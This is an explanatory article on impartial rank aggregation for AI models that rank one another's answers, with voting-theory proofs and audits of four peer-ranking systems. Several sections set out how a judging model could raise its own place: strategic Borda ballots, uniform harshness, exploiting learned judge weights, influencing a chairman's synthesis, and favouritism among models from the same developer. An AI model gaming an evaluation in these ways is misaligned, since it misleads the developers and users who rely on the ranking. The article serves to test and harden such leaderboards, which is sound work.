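# Impartial rank aggregation among AI models that judge one another's outputs

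## How AI models rank one another, and what an impartial ranking means

Peer ranking compares AI models by having them judge one another's answers. Several models answer the same question, each then ranks the answers, and a fixed rule merges the rankings into one. The method needs no human graders and doesn't rely on a single judge, whose preferences would affect every result.

In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), Margalit, Avram and colleagues use the merged ranking as a leaderboard of 12 models that wrote, answered and scored 420 questions among themselves. Peer judgments can also affect what a user reads. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) uses peer scores to pick one of several answers. Language Log's *LLM Council* describes a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which models rank one another's work before a "chairman" model writes the reply. *Improving Large Vision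 and Language Models* (2025) uses peer scores as a training reward.

In all these schemes, the judges are also the contestants. Olckers and Walsh (2022) point out in *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* that classic voting theory assumes voters and candidates are different people. When they are the same, a judge's ranking of the others can change the judge's own place. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many opinions into one decision, a rule is *impartial* if it prevents this.

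### Answers and ballots

Each model submits an answer as a contestant and, as a judge, a *ballot* ranking all the answers. The ranking is meant to measure the answers, so a better answer should raise a model's position by persuading the other judges to place it higher. A model's ballot should not affect its own position. If model B drops model A to last place on its ballot, B's answer is no better than before, and B has done nothing to deserve a higher position.

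Moulin (2010), in *Impartial decision making among peers*, made the same distinction for groups of people who rank one another. He separated each person's self-interested question, "what is my rank?", from their ranking of the others, which is the opinion worth collecting.

A human judge may rank a rival low on purpose, while a language model may do so unintentionally, for instance because it tends to favour its own style of writing. Margalit and colleagues study systematic scoring biases of this sort rather than strategic misreporting. Either way, the judge's ballot has changed its own position in the merged ranking. Impartiality is a property of the merging rule, so it prevents this without anyone having to know why a judge ranked as it did.

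### Merging the ballots

We number the models $1, \dots, n$ and write $\sigma_i$ for the ballot of model $i$. The list $\sigma = (\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n)$ is the *profile*. A rule $f$ takes a profile and returns one ranking $f(\sigma)$, in which position 1 is the top. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects ballots in this form. Every model receives all the answers to a question, including its own, anonymised and in random order, and returns a complete ranking. If a system collects scores instead, sorting a judge's scores produces its ballot, given some way to break ties.

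Suppose three models, A, B and C, submit these ballots:

| Judge | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | C | B |
| B | A | B | C |
| C | B | C | A |

The *Borda rule* awards points by position. With $n$ models, a ballot gives $n-k$ points to the model in position $k$, so here first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. Model A collects 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, B collects 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, and C collects 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the output is A, B, C. A model earns one point for each model below it on each ballot, so its total counts its pairwise wins. The Borda ranking can therefore be computed from just the number of ballots that put each model above each other model.

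The *Kemeny rule* looks for the best compromise ranking, and it needs a measure of how far apart two rankings are. The *Kendall tau distance* is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. A's ballot (A, C, B) and B's ballot (A, B, C) disagree only about B and C, so their distance is 1. A's ballot and C's ballot disagree about every pair, which makes 3. The Kemeny rule returns a ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots:

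$$f(\sigma) \in \arg\min_{\tau} \sum_{i=1}^{n} d(\tau, \sigma_i)$$

In the example, the ranking A, B, C is at distance 1 from A's ballot, 0 from B's and 2 from C's, for a total of 3. The other five possible rankings have totals of 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, so A, B, C wins again.

Borda and Kemeny can produce different rankings. If three ballots rank four models A, B, C, D and a fourth ranks them B, C, D, A, Borda ties A and B at nine points, while Kemeny puts A first. Kemeny also takes much more computation, because the number of possible rankings rises from six for three models to about 479 million for twelve. Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues note in *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other* that the problem is hard in general, though integer programming works in practice. Gao and colleagues nevertheless use Kemeny by default because they found that it matched human rankings best. The advantage looks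 modest. On one of their question sets, the average per-question correlation with the human ranking was 0.367 for Kemeny and 0.302 for Borda, with a standard deviation above 0.5 for both.

### The impartiality condition

Suppose B now changes its ballot from A, B, C to B, A, C, while all the answers and the other two ballots stay the same. The Borda totals become 3 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, and the Kemeny ranking becomes B, A, C. Under either rule, B has moved itself from second place to first.

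*Impartiality* forbids this. Write $\mathrm{pos}_i$ for the position of model $i$ in a ranking and $\sigma_{-i}$ for the ballots of all the other models. A rule is impartial if

$$\mathrm{pos}_i\big(f(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i})\big) = \mathrm{pos}_i\big(f(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i})\big)$$

for every model $i$, every pair of ballots $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_i'$ that it might submit, and every set of ballots from the others. In words, a model's position does not change when only its own ballot changes. Some rules use chance, and for those Kahng and colleagues require that a model's ballot leave its probability of landing in each position unchanged.

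The condition fixes how many models finish above the judge, but not which ones. If B finishes second whatever it submits, its ballot may still determine whether A or C comes first. Berga and Gjorgjiev (2014) proposed a stricter definition, under which a judge cannot influence whether it ranks above or below any given rival. *Impartial Rank Aggregation* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2023) uses the position-based definition because no rule can satisfy the stricter one and also let every model reach every position.

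A ranking rule can be impartial even if the judges are biased and have unequal influence. For example, a rule could always put model A first and copy the order of the other models from A's ballot. This rule is impartial because A is always first and the other ballots are ignored, so no model can change its own position. But A alone decides the order of the other models, so any bias in its ballot carries over to the final ranking.

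Impartiality also does not reward good judging. In *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, Holzman and Moulin (2013) observe that every strategy is dominant under an impartial rule for awarding a single prize, because every report does equally well for someone who cares only about winning. Such a judge has no incentive to lie or to judge carefully. A judge that cares about the rest of the ranking may still have a reason to misreport. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Eberl and Lederer examine a different requirement, strategyproofness, which means that no judge can bring the whole output closer to the judge's true ranking by submitting a false one. They prove that with four or more alternatives, no rule that treats all judges alike can satisfy both strategyproofness and unanimity.

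### Where the idea came from

The idea began with de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), who asked in *Impartial division of a dollar* how partners should split a sum when their claims are partly a matter of opinion. In their scheme, each partner reports only the relative shares that the others deserve, and the report doesn't affect that partner's own share. Partners therefore can't increase their own shares overtly, by rating themselves highly, or covertly, by marking others down.

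Work on choosing winners followed, including Holzman and Moulin's study of prizes. Ranking needed separate treatment because an impartial division of credit does not yield an impartial ranking. Kahng and colleagues explain that if partners are sorted by the size of their shares, one of them can still climb by shrinking another's share. Moulin had already stated the impartiality condition for rankings in his 2010 talk, and *Impartial ranking of peers* (Holzman and Moulin, 2011) presented rules in which each participant reports a full ranking. In 2018 Kahng and colleagues designed randomised impartial rules that approximate familiar ones such as Kemeny. Cembrano and colleagues then worked out which other properties a deterministic impartial rule can have.

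### What else a ranking rule should do

Those further properties matter because impartiality alone does not make a rule useful. A rule that always lists the models alphabetically is impartial, because no model's ballot can change its own position, but it ignores the judges' evaluations entirely. The further properties, defined following Cembrano and colleagues, make the ranking depend on the ballots.

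The mildest requirement is *individual full rank*, which says that for every model and every position, the rule must put that model in that position under at least one profile. The alphabetical rule and the rule that always puts A first both fail this requirement.

A rule can pass this test and still be unable to produce some rankings. Suppose the model with the most Borda points comes first and the others follow in a fixed cycle, so that the only possible outputs are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Every model can reach every position, but no profile produces A, C, B. *Non-imposition* excludes such rules by requiring that each of the $n!$ possible rankings be the output for some profile. Holzman and Moulin describe an impartial method for four participants that also fails this condition, since it can put anyone in any position but produces only 15 of the 24 rankings.

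Even a rule that satisfies non-imposition can produce unreasonable rankings. If the Borda rule is reversed so that the model with the fewest points comes first, every ranking is still possible, but when all the judges submit the same ballot, the rule returns it in reverse. *Weak unanimity* prevents this by requiring that $f(\sigma) = r$ whenever $\sigma_i = r$ for every $i$.

Weak unanimity applies only when all the ballots are identical, which will seldom happen with more than a handful of models. A rule that returns the common ranking when the ballots are identical and alphabetical order otherwise would satisfy it. Under that rule, if all the judges put C above A but disagreed about where B belongs, the output would still place A above C. *Unanimity* rules this out by requiring the output to place model $j$ above model $k$ whenever every ballot does.

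These four conditions can be ordered so that each implies the next. Unanimity implies weak unanimity, because identical ballots agree on every pair. Weak unanimity implies non-imposition, because the judges can obtain any ranking by all submitting it. Non-imposition implies individual full rank, because a rule that can produce every ranking can put any model in any position.

*Monotonicity* is separate from the ladder. It requires that if a model moves up on one ballot while the order of the others stays the same, the model must not move down in the output. A rule that ranks models by how many second places they receive breaks this condition, because a model that moves from second to first on a ballot loses a second place. This failure would be serious among AI models, because a model could write a better answer, rise on another judge's ballot, and drop in the ranking as a result.

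The alphabetical rule is impartial and monotone, but it fails all four conditions on the ladder. The Borda rule, with a fixed order for breaking ties, has all of these properties except impartiality. It satisfies unanimity, and therefore the three weaker conditions, because a model that every ballot places above another earns more points. It is monotone because moving a model up on a ballot raises that model's total and never raises a rival's.

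## Testing a scheme: why leaving out self-votes is not enough

Many peer-ranking schemes discard each judge's vote on its own answer. This removes the most obvious way for a model to promote itself, but it does not make the ranking impartial. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that on their own leaderboard, a model can still change its own rank through the scores it gives competitors. Anyone who can rerun a merging rule can check whether this happens.

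### The ballot-replacement test

The test follows directly from the definition of impartiality:

1. Merge a profile of ballots and note one judge's position.
2. Replace that judge's ballot with a different one and keep all the other ballots fixed.
3. Merge again. If the judge's position has changed, the rule is not impartial.

A move in either direction counts as a failure. If a judge loses a place by ranking a strong rival first, the rule has penalised an honest ballot. The second merge must repeat every step that uses the ballots, including the calculation of judge weights if the scheme derives them from ballots. For rules that use chance, the tester compares probabilities instead of positions.

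A single case in which a judge moves its own position by changing its ballot proves that a rule fails, but a proof that the rule passes must cover every judge, every profile and every replacement ballot. With four models and no self-votes, each judge has six possible ballots, so there are $6^4 = 1{,}296$ profiles and a computer can check them all. With twelve models, each judge has almost 40 million possible ballots, and there are about $10^{91}$ profiles, too many to check one by one.

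A complete check only needs to test swaps between neighbouring entries on a ballot. A series of these swaps turns any ballot into any other, so if a judge's position differs between two ballots, it must change at one of the swaps along the way. A rule is therefore impartial exactly when no swap of neighbours, on any ballot in any profile, changes the position of the judge who submitted that ballot. This leaves 5,184 comparisons for four models, but the check is still infeasible for twelve.

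For larger groups, a tester can start from the ballots the models submitted and look for a change to one judge's ballot that alters that judge's own position. A good first candidate is a ballot that moves the rival ranked just above the judge to last place. A program can also try swaps one at a time, keep those that narrow the gap to that rival, and restart from a random ballot when it gets stuck. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence of impartiality. Proof has to come from how the rule is built, for instance by showing that it never uses a model's ballot to calculate that model's position.

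### Borda without self-votes

Suppose four models each rank the other three, and the Borda rule gives 2, 1 and 0 points:

| Judge | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | D |
| B | C | A | D |
| C | B | A | D |
| D | A | B | C |

The totals are B 5, A 4, C 3 and D 0, so A comes second.

A can move into first place by ranking the weakest model first and its strongest rival last. The other judges give A 4 points, B 3, C 2 and D 0. A has 2, 1 and 0 points to give out, and a rival stays below A if its total is under 4. A can therefore submit the ballot D, C, B, which makes the totals A 4, B 3, C 3 and D 2.

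The same method finds a judge's best Borda ballot for any number of models. The judge goes through its rivals in order, starting with the one that has the most points from the other judges. It gives each rival the smallest unused number of points if that keeps the rival below the judge. Otherwise, it sets the rival aside and gives it one of the large values left at the end. For twelve models, this takes eleven steps instead of a search through 40 million ballots.

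A's score stayed at 4 because A's ballot gives A no points. But the ballot does give points to A's rivals, and A's rank depends on their scores too. Of A's six possible ballots, the two that rank B first leave A second, one puts A alone in first place, and the other three produce a tie for first.

### A separate count for each model

An obvious fix is to set each model's position using a count that omits its own ballot. A's position would come from the ballots of B, C and D, B's from those of A, C and D, and so on. No model's ballot could affect its own position, but the four separate counts may put two or more models in the same position.

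They don't with the original ballots in the example above. Without A's ballot, the totals are A 4, B 3, C 2 and D 0, so A comes first. Without B's ballot, they are B 5, A 3, C 1 and D 0, so B also comes first. Choosing between them by comparing A's 4 points with B's 5 would bring back the original Borda rule and its flaw, because those are the ordinary totals, and A's ballot supplied two of B's five points.

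Another profile shows that the problem does not depend on Borda:

| Judge | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | D |
| B | C | D | A |
| C | D | A | B |
| D | A | B | C |

Suppose four models, A, B, C and D, each rank the others in cyclic order, starting with the model after itself. Renaming A as B, B as C, C as D and D as A, both as judges and as contestants, leaves the set of ballots unchanged. If the counting method treats models alike, as Kemeny does, renaming the models only renames the result. A must then get the same position in the count without A's ballot as B gets in the count without B's ballot, and the same goes for C and D. All four models end up in the same position, which is not a ranking.

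With Borda points, each model ties for first in its own count with the model before it in the cycle. Breaking ties alphabetically puts A first in its count and B, C and D second in theirs, so no model comes third or fourth. The ordinary Borda rule is not impartial, but it avoids this problem because it breaks all the ties within one count.

An impartial rule has to fit the models' positions into one ranking without letting any model's ballot influence its own position. Holzman and Moulin say that their impartial rules treat participants unequally and that this is inevitable when people evaluate themselves. Choosing the more influential judges at random restores equal treatment before the draw.

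### Unanimous opinions that the ranking reverses

Leaving out self-votes can also produce bad rankings when nobody is trying to manipulate the result. Ng and Sun (2003), in *Exclusion of self evaluations in peer ratings*, showed that it can put B above A even though everyone, including B, puts A above B. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three judges give these marks out of 10:

| Judge | Mark for A | Mark for B |
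|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 5 |

Every judge marks A one point above B. But without the self-marks, A has 3 + 6 = 9 and B has 9 + 5 = 14. B comes out ahead because its total includes a mark from A, a generous judge, while A's total includes one from B, a harsh judge.

Rankings limit this effect because every judge gives out the same set of points. Suppose $n$ judges use the Borda rule without self-votes and all consider A better than B. The $n-2$ judges other than A and B each give A at least one point more than B, so A leads by at least $n-2$ points before A and B vote. In the worst case for A, A gives B the maximum of $n-2$ points and B gives A none, which cancels the minimum lead. A and B can therefore tie, but B cannot finish ahead on points. According to the Japanese research database KAKEN, Ohseto showed that adding up marks satisfies unanimity and monotonicity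 when the permitted marks are very restricted, but that no method satisfies both under looser restrictions.

Once self-evaluations are removed, no ranking rule can always respect unanimous agreement among the remaining judges. The cyclic profile above shows why. Only C and D ranked both A and B, and both put A higher. Similarly, both judges who ranked B and C put B higher, both who ranked C and D put C higher, and both who ranked D and A put D higher. No ranking can have A above B, B above C, C above D and D above A.

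The result goes back to Ando, Ohara and Yamamoto's *Impossibility Theorems on Mutual Evaluation*. Okumura's *Collective Evaluation Problem* (2024) extended it to panels in which each judge evaluates some subset of the candidates. Whether a rule can always respect agreement depends on a graph in which a line joins any two candidates that at least one judge compared. Such a rule exists exactly when, for every closed loop in the graph, a single judge evaluated all the candidates on it. In a peer panel without self-evaluations, one loop runs through all the models, but no judge has ranked all of them, so no such rule exists.

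Adding one judge who ranks everyone would meet Okumura's condition, but it can give one of the judges complete control over the ranking. In *Social Welfare Function for Restricted Preference Domain*, Ohbo, Tsurutani and colleagues show that, with such a judge, this happens under any rule that follows the judges when they agree and orders any two candidates based only on how the judges order those two.

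Ng and Sun also proved a broader impossibility. When self-marks are excluded, no ranking method satisfies a set of conditions that includes monotonicity, weak unanimity and neutrality (treating all candidates alike). This theorem does not settle what an impartial rule can do, although some of its conditions share names with those in the previous section. It concerns numerical marks instead of rankings, and it assumes that self-marks are excluded, which the Borda example showed is different from impartiality. The agreement in Ng and Sun's example also concerns a single pair of candidates, whereas weak unanimity as defined above applies only when all the complete ballots are identical. Impartial rules that satisfy weak unanimity exist for five or more models, and in those rules each judge's ballot includes the judge itself. Cembrano and colleagues prove that the stronger condition, unanimity,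 is incompatible with impartiality.

### Four systems and the ways a model can move its own place

Existing systems differ in how much they let a model affect its own rank. In Agents-as-Peers, each of the 12 models wrote 35 of the 420 questions and scored every answer from 1 to 10. Without self-scores, each answer has 11 scores, for a total of 55,440, and the leaderboard ranks models by the average of these scores. In *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), 20 models wrote 100 dilemmas about conflicts between people, responded to all of them and judged the responses.

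In *PiCO*, Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 15 models compare pairs of answers to questions from public datasets, and learned how much weight to give each judge. The fourth system is Karpathy's LLM Council, which has a chairman model.

The table lists the channels, apart from its answers, through which a model could affect its place in each system.

| Channel | Agents-as-Peers | Language Model Council | PiCO | LLM Council |
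|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on its own answer | Left out | Counted | Other models judge | Counted |
| Verdicts on rivals | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Judge weight | Equal | Strong votes count three times | Learned; weakest judges removed | Equal |
| Questions it wrote | 35 of 420 | 5 of 100 | None | None |
| Comments that others read | None | None | None | Chairman reads them |
| Special role | None | Reference model | None | Chairman |

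#### Verdicts on its own answer

The Language Model Council includes self-votes in its main ranking. Zhao and colleagues assume that a model without memory can judge its own response, but expect that leaving out self-grading may become the default if models start to remember what they wrote. Twelve of the 20 models rated themselves above the council's score for them, though this ranking stayed similar when the researchers removed the self-graded comparisons. The rule still fails the test, because a model can raise its score by changing its vote on its own response.

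A published copy of the LLM Council code sends every model the same list of anonymised answers, including its own, then ranks the models by average position. When all ballots are complete, this gives the same order as Borda. The previous section's example, in which B moved from second to first by changing its ballot, therefore applies here.

#### Verdicts on rivals

Agents-as-Peers leaves out self-scores, but each judge still supplies one eleventh of every rival's average. If a judge lowers its scores for one rival by a point on every question, that rival's average falls by about 0.09 points and the judge's own average stays the same. Changing every score for that rival from 10 to 1 would lower its average by about 0.82 points.

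The judge can also gain by being harsh to everyone. If it scores every rival one point lower, each of the eleven loses 0.09 points and the judge loses nothing. In Agents-as-Peers, harsher judges tended to rank higher, with a correlation of −0.685 between a model's generosity as a judge and its own score. Leaving out self-scores produces some of this correlation automatically, though stronger models may also be stricter. When Margalit and colleagues adjusted for differences in severity, no model moved more than two places and the top five kept their order. This adjustment corrects for general harshness but not for a judge that marks down a particular rival.

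The leaderboard is still informative. Peer scores correlated with accuracy at 0.904 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and at 0.873 on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. Self-scores correlated with accuracy at only 0.538 on TruthfulQA. On questions the models wrote themselves, peer scores correlated with one human annotator's ratings at 0.520. But these figures describe the ballots the models actually submitted, and don't show whether a model could change its own rank by submitting a different ballot. That limitation would matter more if developers trained models to climb the leaderboard.

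In the Language Model Council, one model's score is fixed, but its rank can still change. The judges compare every response with one from the same reference model, Qwen-1.5-32B, which is also a council member. The reference model always scores 50, however the judges vote. It came sixth, just behind Claude 3 Opus at 50.1 and Gemini 1.0 Pro at 50.6. Its verdicts make up one twentieth of the total, so it could have overtaken Claude 3 Opus by favouring that model roughly two percentage points less often. Every comparison it judges also includes its own response.

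Zhao and colleagues also simulated unreliable judges by adding fake council members that voted at random, and found that larger councils were less affected. This is good evidence about noise, but weaker evidence about a judge whose errors consistently hurt one close rival, because random votes do not target any particular model.

#### Judge weights

PiCO gives a model's verdicts a further, indirect way to affect its place. If judge $s$ has weight $w_s$, model $j$'s score is the weighted number of comparisons it wins:

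$$G_j = \sum_{(j,k,s)} w_s \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{judge } s \text{ prefers } j \text{ to } k]$$

The sum runs over the comparisons between $j$ and other models $k$. PiCO chooses the weights that correlate most strongly with the scores, on the assumption that models with better answers are also better judges. It also removes the lowest-scoring judges one at a time until 60% of the judges are gone. A model's verdicts therefore affect its rivals' scores, which in turn affect how much weight those rivals have when they judge that model.

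The Borda example shows the effect in a simpler form. Suppose a second count weights each judge's ballot by that judge's Borda total. With A's original ballot, the weights are A 4, B 5, C 3 and D 0, and the weighted totals are B 14, C 14, A 8 and D 0. If A instead submits D, C, B, the weights become A 4, B 3, C 3 and D 2, and the weighted totals become A 10, C 10, B 8 and D 8. Moving D up gives weight to the only judge that ranks A first, so this time A's own score rises from 8 to 10, even though A never voted for itself.

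The weights make PiCO more accurate. Its rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.84 to 0.90 on three datasets, compared with 0.73 to 0.80 for two simple voting methods. Ning and colleagues also found that giving stronger models more weight worked better than the reverse. Zhao and colleagues found only a weak link between how well a model responded and how well it judged, although they measured qualities such as a judge's consistency, not its accuracy. PiCO's measure of bias uses each model's verdicts on its own answers, so an auditor should also check that those verdicts stay out of PiCO's scores.

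The Language Model Council's scoring counts a strong preference as three wins, so a judge can give its own votes more weight by expressing strong preferences.

#### Questions and comments

Even under an impartial merging rule, a model could still change its position through the questions it writes. In Agents-as-Peers, models scored on average only 0.039 points higher on their own questions than on the others. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 lower. Since a model writes one twelfth of the questions, Gemini's advantage adds about 0.03 points to its overall average. A judge could lower a rival's average by more than that by marking each of its answers one point lower. Leaving a model's own questions out of its average would remove the direct advantage, but each model would then be scored on a slightly different set of questions.

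The basic test holds the other ballots fixed, so it misses any influence that passes through comments. If C reads A's criticism of B before ranking the answers, A may improve its own place by changing C's ballot. To detect this, the tester has to replace everything A writes as a judge and rerun every judge that reads it. None of the four systems shows one judge's comments to another, but Zhao and colleagues mention a method called PRD in which models discuss their evaluations.

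In the LLM Council, the chairman receives the judges' full reviews and the original answers labelled with the models' names, but not the average positions. A model can therefore affect how much of its own answer appears in the final reply by criticising the others, even if its rank stays the same. The code also allows a council member to be the chairman, in which case it decides how to use its own answer.

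#### Models from the same developer

Replacing one ballot at a time can also miss the combined effect of related models. Agents-as-Peers includes two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each model in a pair votes on the other. *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI models gave one another higher scores in a separate league of eight models. To test for *group impartiality*, which extends impartiality to a set of models, the tester replaces all the ballots from one developer's models together and checks whether any of those models changes position.

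## Which guarantees can be combined, and for how many models

Which conditions an impartial ranking rule can satisfy depends on the number of models. With two or three models, an impartial rule cannot satisfy even individual full rank, the weakest of the conditions above. With five or more, an impartial rule can return any ranking on which all the judges agree. No impartial rule satisfies unanimity, which requires the ranking to preserve the judges' agreement about any single pair, for any number of models. The table covers rules that do not use chance, and most of its entries come from Cembrano and colleagues.

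| Property, together with impartiality | 2 or 3 models | 4 models | 5 or more models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Individual full rank | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| Individual full rank and monotonicity | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| Non-imposition | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| Weak unanimity | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
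| Non-imposition and monotonicity | Impossible | Impossible | Open |
| Unanimity | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

### Two or three models

For two models, A and B, the proof takes two lines:

1. A's ballot cannot move A, and B always takes the position that A leaves, so A's ballot cannot change the ranking.
2. The same goes for B's ballot, so the ranking never changes.

With three models, a judge can affect the order of the other two. But Cembrano and colleagues show that no impartial rule can produce both a ranking and its cyclic shift, which moves the last model to the front (A, B, C becomes C, A, B).

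To see why, suppose a profile $\sigma$ gives A, B, C and another profile $\tau$ gives C, A, B. If A alone switches from its ballot in $\sigma$ to its ballot in $\tau$, A must stay first, so the output is A, B, C or A, C, B.

- **If it is A, B, C**, replace C's ballot with its ballot from $\tau$ too. C must stay third. But the profile now differs from $\tau$ only in B's ballot, and B is third under $\tau$, so B must be third as well.
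- **If it is A, C, B**, replace B's ballot instead. B must stay third. The profile now differs from $\tau$ only in C's ballot, so C must be first, which leaves A second. Now give A back its ballot from $\sigma$. A must stay second, but the profile differs from $\sigma$ only in B's ballot, and B is second under $\sigma$.

Both cases put two models in one position, so no such rule exists.

The six possible rankings of three models, A, B and C, form two cycles. One contains ABC, CAB and BCA, and the other contains ACB, BAC and CBA. An impartial rule can ever output at most one ranking from each cycle, so it has at most two possible outputs and no model can reach all three positions.

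This also explains Holzman and Moulin's list of all the impartial rules for three participants. Two rankings from different cycles always agree on exactly one model's position. For example, A, B, C and A, C, B both put A first. If a rule can produce both, only A's ballot can determine which one it produces, because B's or C's ballot would be changing its own model's position. Every impartial rule for three models therefore either ignores the ballots or fixes one model's position and lets that model rank the other two.

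### Four models or more

With four models, a rule can be impartial and monotone and still let every model reach every position. Holzman and Moulin had an example by 2011, though they point out that it uses very little of the information in the ballots.

Weak unanimity is still impossible with four models. Cembrano and colleagues wrote the conditions as linear constraints and used a computer to find a small set of profiles on which no rule could satisfy them all. They did not print the counterexample because it is large, so this result relies on a computation, unlike the proofs for two and three models.

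The same result rules out non-imposition for four models. Suppose an impartial rule $f$ could produce every ranking. For each ranking $r$, choose one profile that makes $f$ return $r$. Define a new rule that applies $f$ after replacing each judge $i$'s ballot $r$ with judge $i$'s ballot in the profile chosen for $r$. When all the judges submit $r$, the replacements recreate the chosen profile, so the new rule returns $r$. The new rule is still impartial because each replacement depends only on that judge's own ballot. It would therefore be both impartial and weakly unanimous, which the computer result excludes.

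Weak unanimity is possible with five or more models. Holzman and Moulin announced this for six or more, under the name "unanimity", and Cembrano and colleagues lowered the number to five. With six or more models, Cembrano and colleagues can also ensure that every judge's ballot affects the output for some combination of ballots.

### Why no impartial rule satisfies unanimity

The proof for three models, numbered 1, 2 and 3, starts with all the judges submitting the ranking 2, 3, 1. The judges then switch one at a time to the ranking 1, 2, 3.

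| Profile | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | What the conditions require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 3, 1 | Output 2, 3, 1 |
| Judge 3 switches | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | Output 2, 3, 1 |
| Judge 2 switches | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Model 2 first |
| Judge 1 switches | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Model 1 both first and not first |

1. At the start, unanimity makes the output 2, 3, 1.
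2. When judge 3 switches, impartiality keeps model 3 in second place. Every ballot still has model 2 above model 3, so model 2 must be first.
3. When judge 2 switches, impartiality keeps model 2 in first place. Model 1 is therefore not first.
4. When judge 1 switches, impartiality prevents model 1 from moving into first place. But all three ballots now read 1, 2, 3, so unanimity requires model 1 to be first.

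For $n$ models, every judge starts with the ranking 2, 3, …, $n$, 1. The judges then switch one at a time to 1, 2, …, $n$, starting with judge $n$ and ending with judge 1. Every ballot ranks models 2 to $n$ in the same order. Just before judge 1 switches, model 2 is still first, which leads to the same contradiction.

The argument also shows that an impartial rule for five models that satisfies weak unanimity must sometimes reverse two models whose order all the judges agree on. Weak unanimity ensures that the rule gives the right output for the first and last profiles. In the profiles between them, the judges disagree only about whether model 1 is the best or the worst, and all five rank the others in the order 2, 3, 4, 5. For at least one of these profiles, the rule reverses two of those four models.

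Choosing the ranking by lottery does not help if every ranking the lottery might select must respect unanimity. The proof still works because each step fixes a model's position with certainty, and under an impartial lottery a judge cannot change the probabilities of its own positions.

Gjorgjiev (2013), in *On the ranking of social alternatives*, proved a version of this result for groups whose members rank only the others. Kahng and colleagues credit Moulin with observing another version, that a deterministic impartial rule cannot satisfy unanimity, which economists also call Pareto efficiency.

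### How this differs from Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, the best-known impossibility result in social choice, also involves unanimity. With three or more alternatives and at least two voters, no ranking rule can satisfy unanimity and both of these conditions:

- **Non-dictatorship:** no single voter's ballot always becomes the output.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the output order of two alternatives depends only on how each voter orders those two.

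Most voting systems in use today violate independence, the most controversial of Arrow's conditions. The Borda rule also violates it, because moving C between A and B on a ballot widens the gap between A's points and B's.

Giving up independence does not help in peer ranking. Impartiality is stronger than non-dictatorship, because a dictator's ballot would determine the dictator's own position. The proof above shows that impartiality conflicts with unanimity without using independence, and the conflict already arises with two models. An impartial rule will therefore sometimes overrule a unanimous opinion about a pair of models.

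### Preventing a judge from choosing who finishes above it

An impartial rule still lets a judge influence who finishes above it, and Kahng and colleagues use an online job market to explain why this could matter. An employer is more likely to hire the second-place applicant if the first-place one is weak. Similarly, if a company tries the top three models on its own tasks before choosing one, each model's chances improve when the other two are poor.

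To prevent this, Kahng and colleagues define *strong impartiality*, which requires that a judge's ballot cannot change which models finish above that judge. This amounts to Berga and Gjorgjiev's condition that a judge cannot affect whether it finishes above or below any given rival.

The condition is very restrictive because, for any two models A and B, neither model's ballot may affect which of them finishes higher, so the other judges must decide. With three models, C alone decides between A and B, A alone between B and C, and B alone between C and A. If every judge could decide either way, some set of ballots would put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible in a ranking.

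To avoid that cycle and its reverse, the rule must fix the order of two pairs in advance, one for each cycle. These fixed orders always keep one model in first or last place. For instance, if B always beats both A and C, B is always first.

Cembrano and colleagues note that a strongly impartial rule can do better for the other models if it gives one model a fixed position. For example, it could always put D last and copy the order of A, B and C from D's ballot.

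Strong impartiality also prevents a rule from staying close to Borda. Kahng and colleagues prove that no strongly impartial rule can put every model within a tenth of the list's length of its Borda position with a probability of two-thirds. This holds even if the share of judges preferring any model to any other may be changed by up to a seventh before the Borda positions are calculated. The result covers deterministic rules and randomised rules that choose at random among deterministic, strongly impartial ones. Ordinary impartiality seems the more practical requirement unless users care a great deal about which models surround the one they choose.

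### Judges that care about other models' places

Under an impartial rule, a model can still move another model from the same developer up the ranking. Group impartiality would prevent this, but what a rule can guarantee then depends on the number of developers as well as the number of models. Suppose all the models on a panel come from two developers. The two-model proof then applies with developers in place of models. The positions of each developer's models can depend only on the other developer's ballots. But each developer's models fill the positions that the other's leave free, so neither developer's ballots can change which positions go to which developer. If one developer's models hold positions 1 and 3 under some set of ballots, they hold those positions under every set, and the ballots can only decide which of its models goes where.

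A judge might also care about the whole ranking. Eberl and Lederer's strategyproofness covers this case. They use Kendall tau distance to measure how close the output is to the judge's true ranking.

A rule can be strategyproof without being impartial, as the Kemeny rule is with three alternatives and suitable tie-breaking. In the earlier Kemeny example with three models, the output exactly matched B's original ballot. B then took first place by changing its ballot, but this moved the output away from the original ballot. The change is a gain if B's only goal is a higher place, but a loss if its goal is an output that matches its original ballot.

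With four alternatives, the Kemeny rule is no longer strategyproof. In an example with five judges, Eberl and Lederer start from these ballots:

| Judge | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | C, D, A, B |
| 3 | D, B, A, C |
| 4 | B, C, D, A |
| 5 | A, D, C, B |

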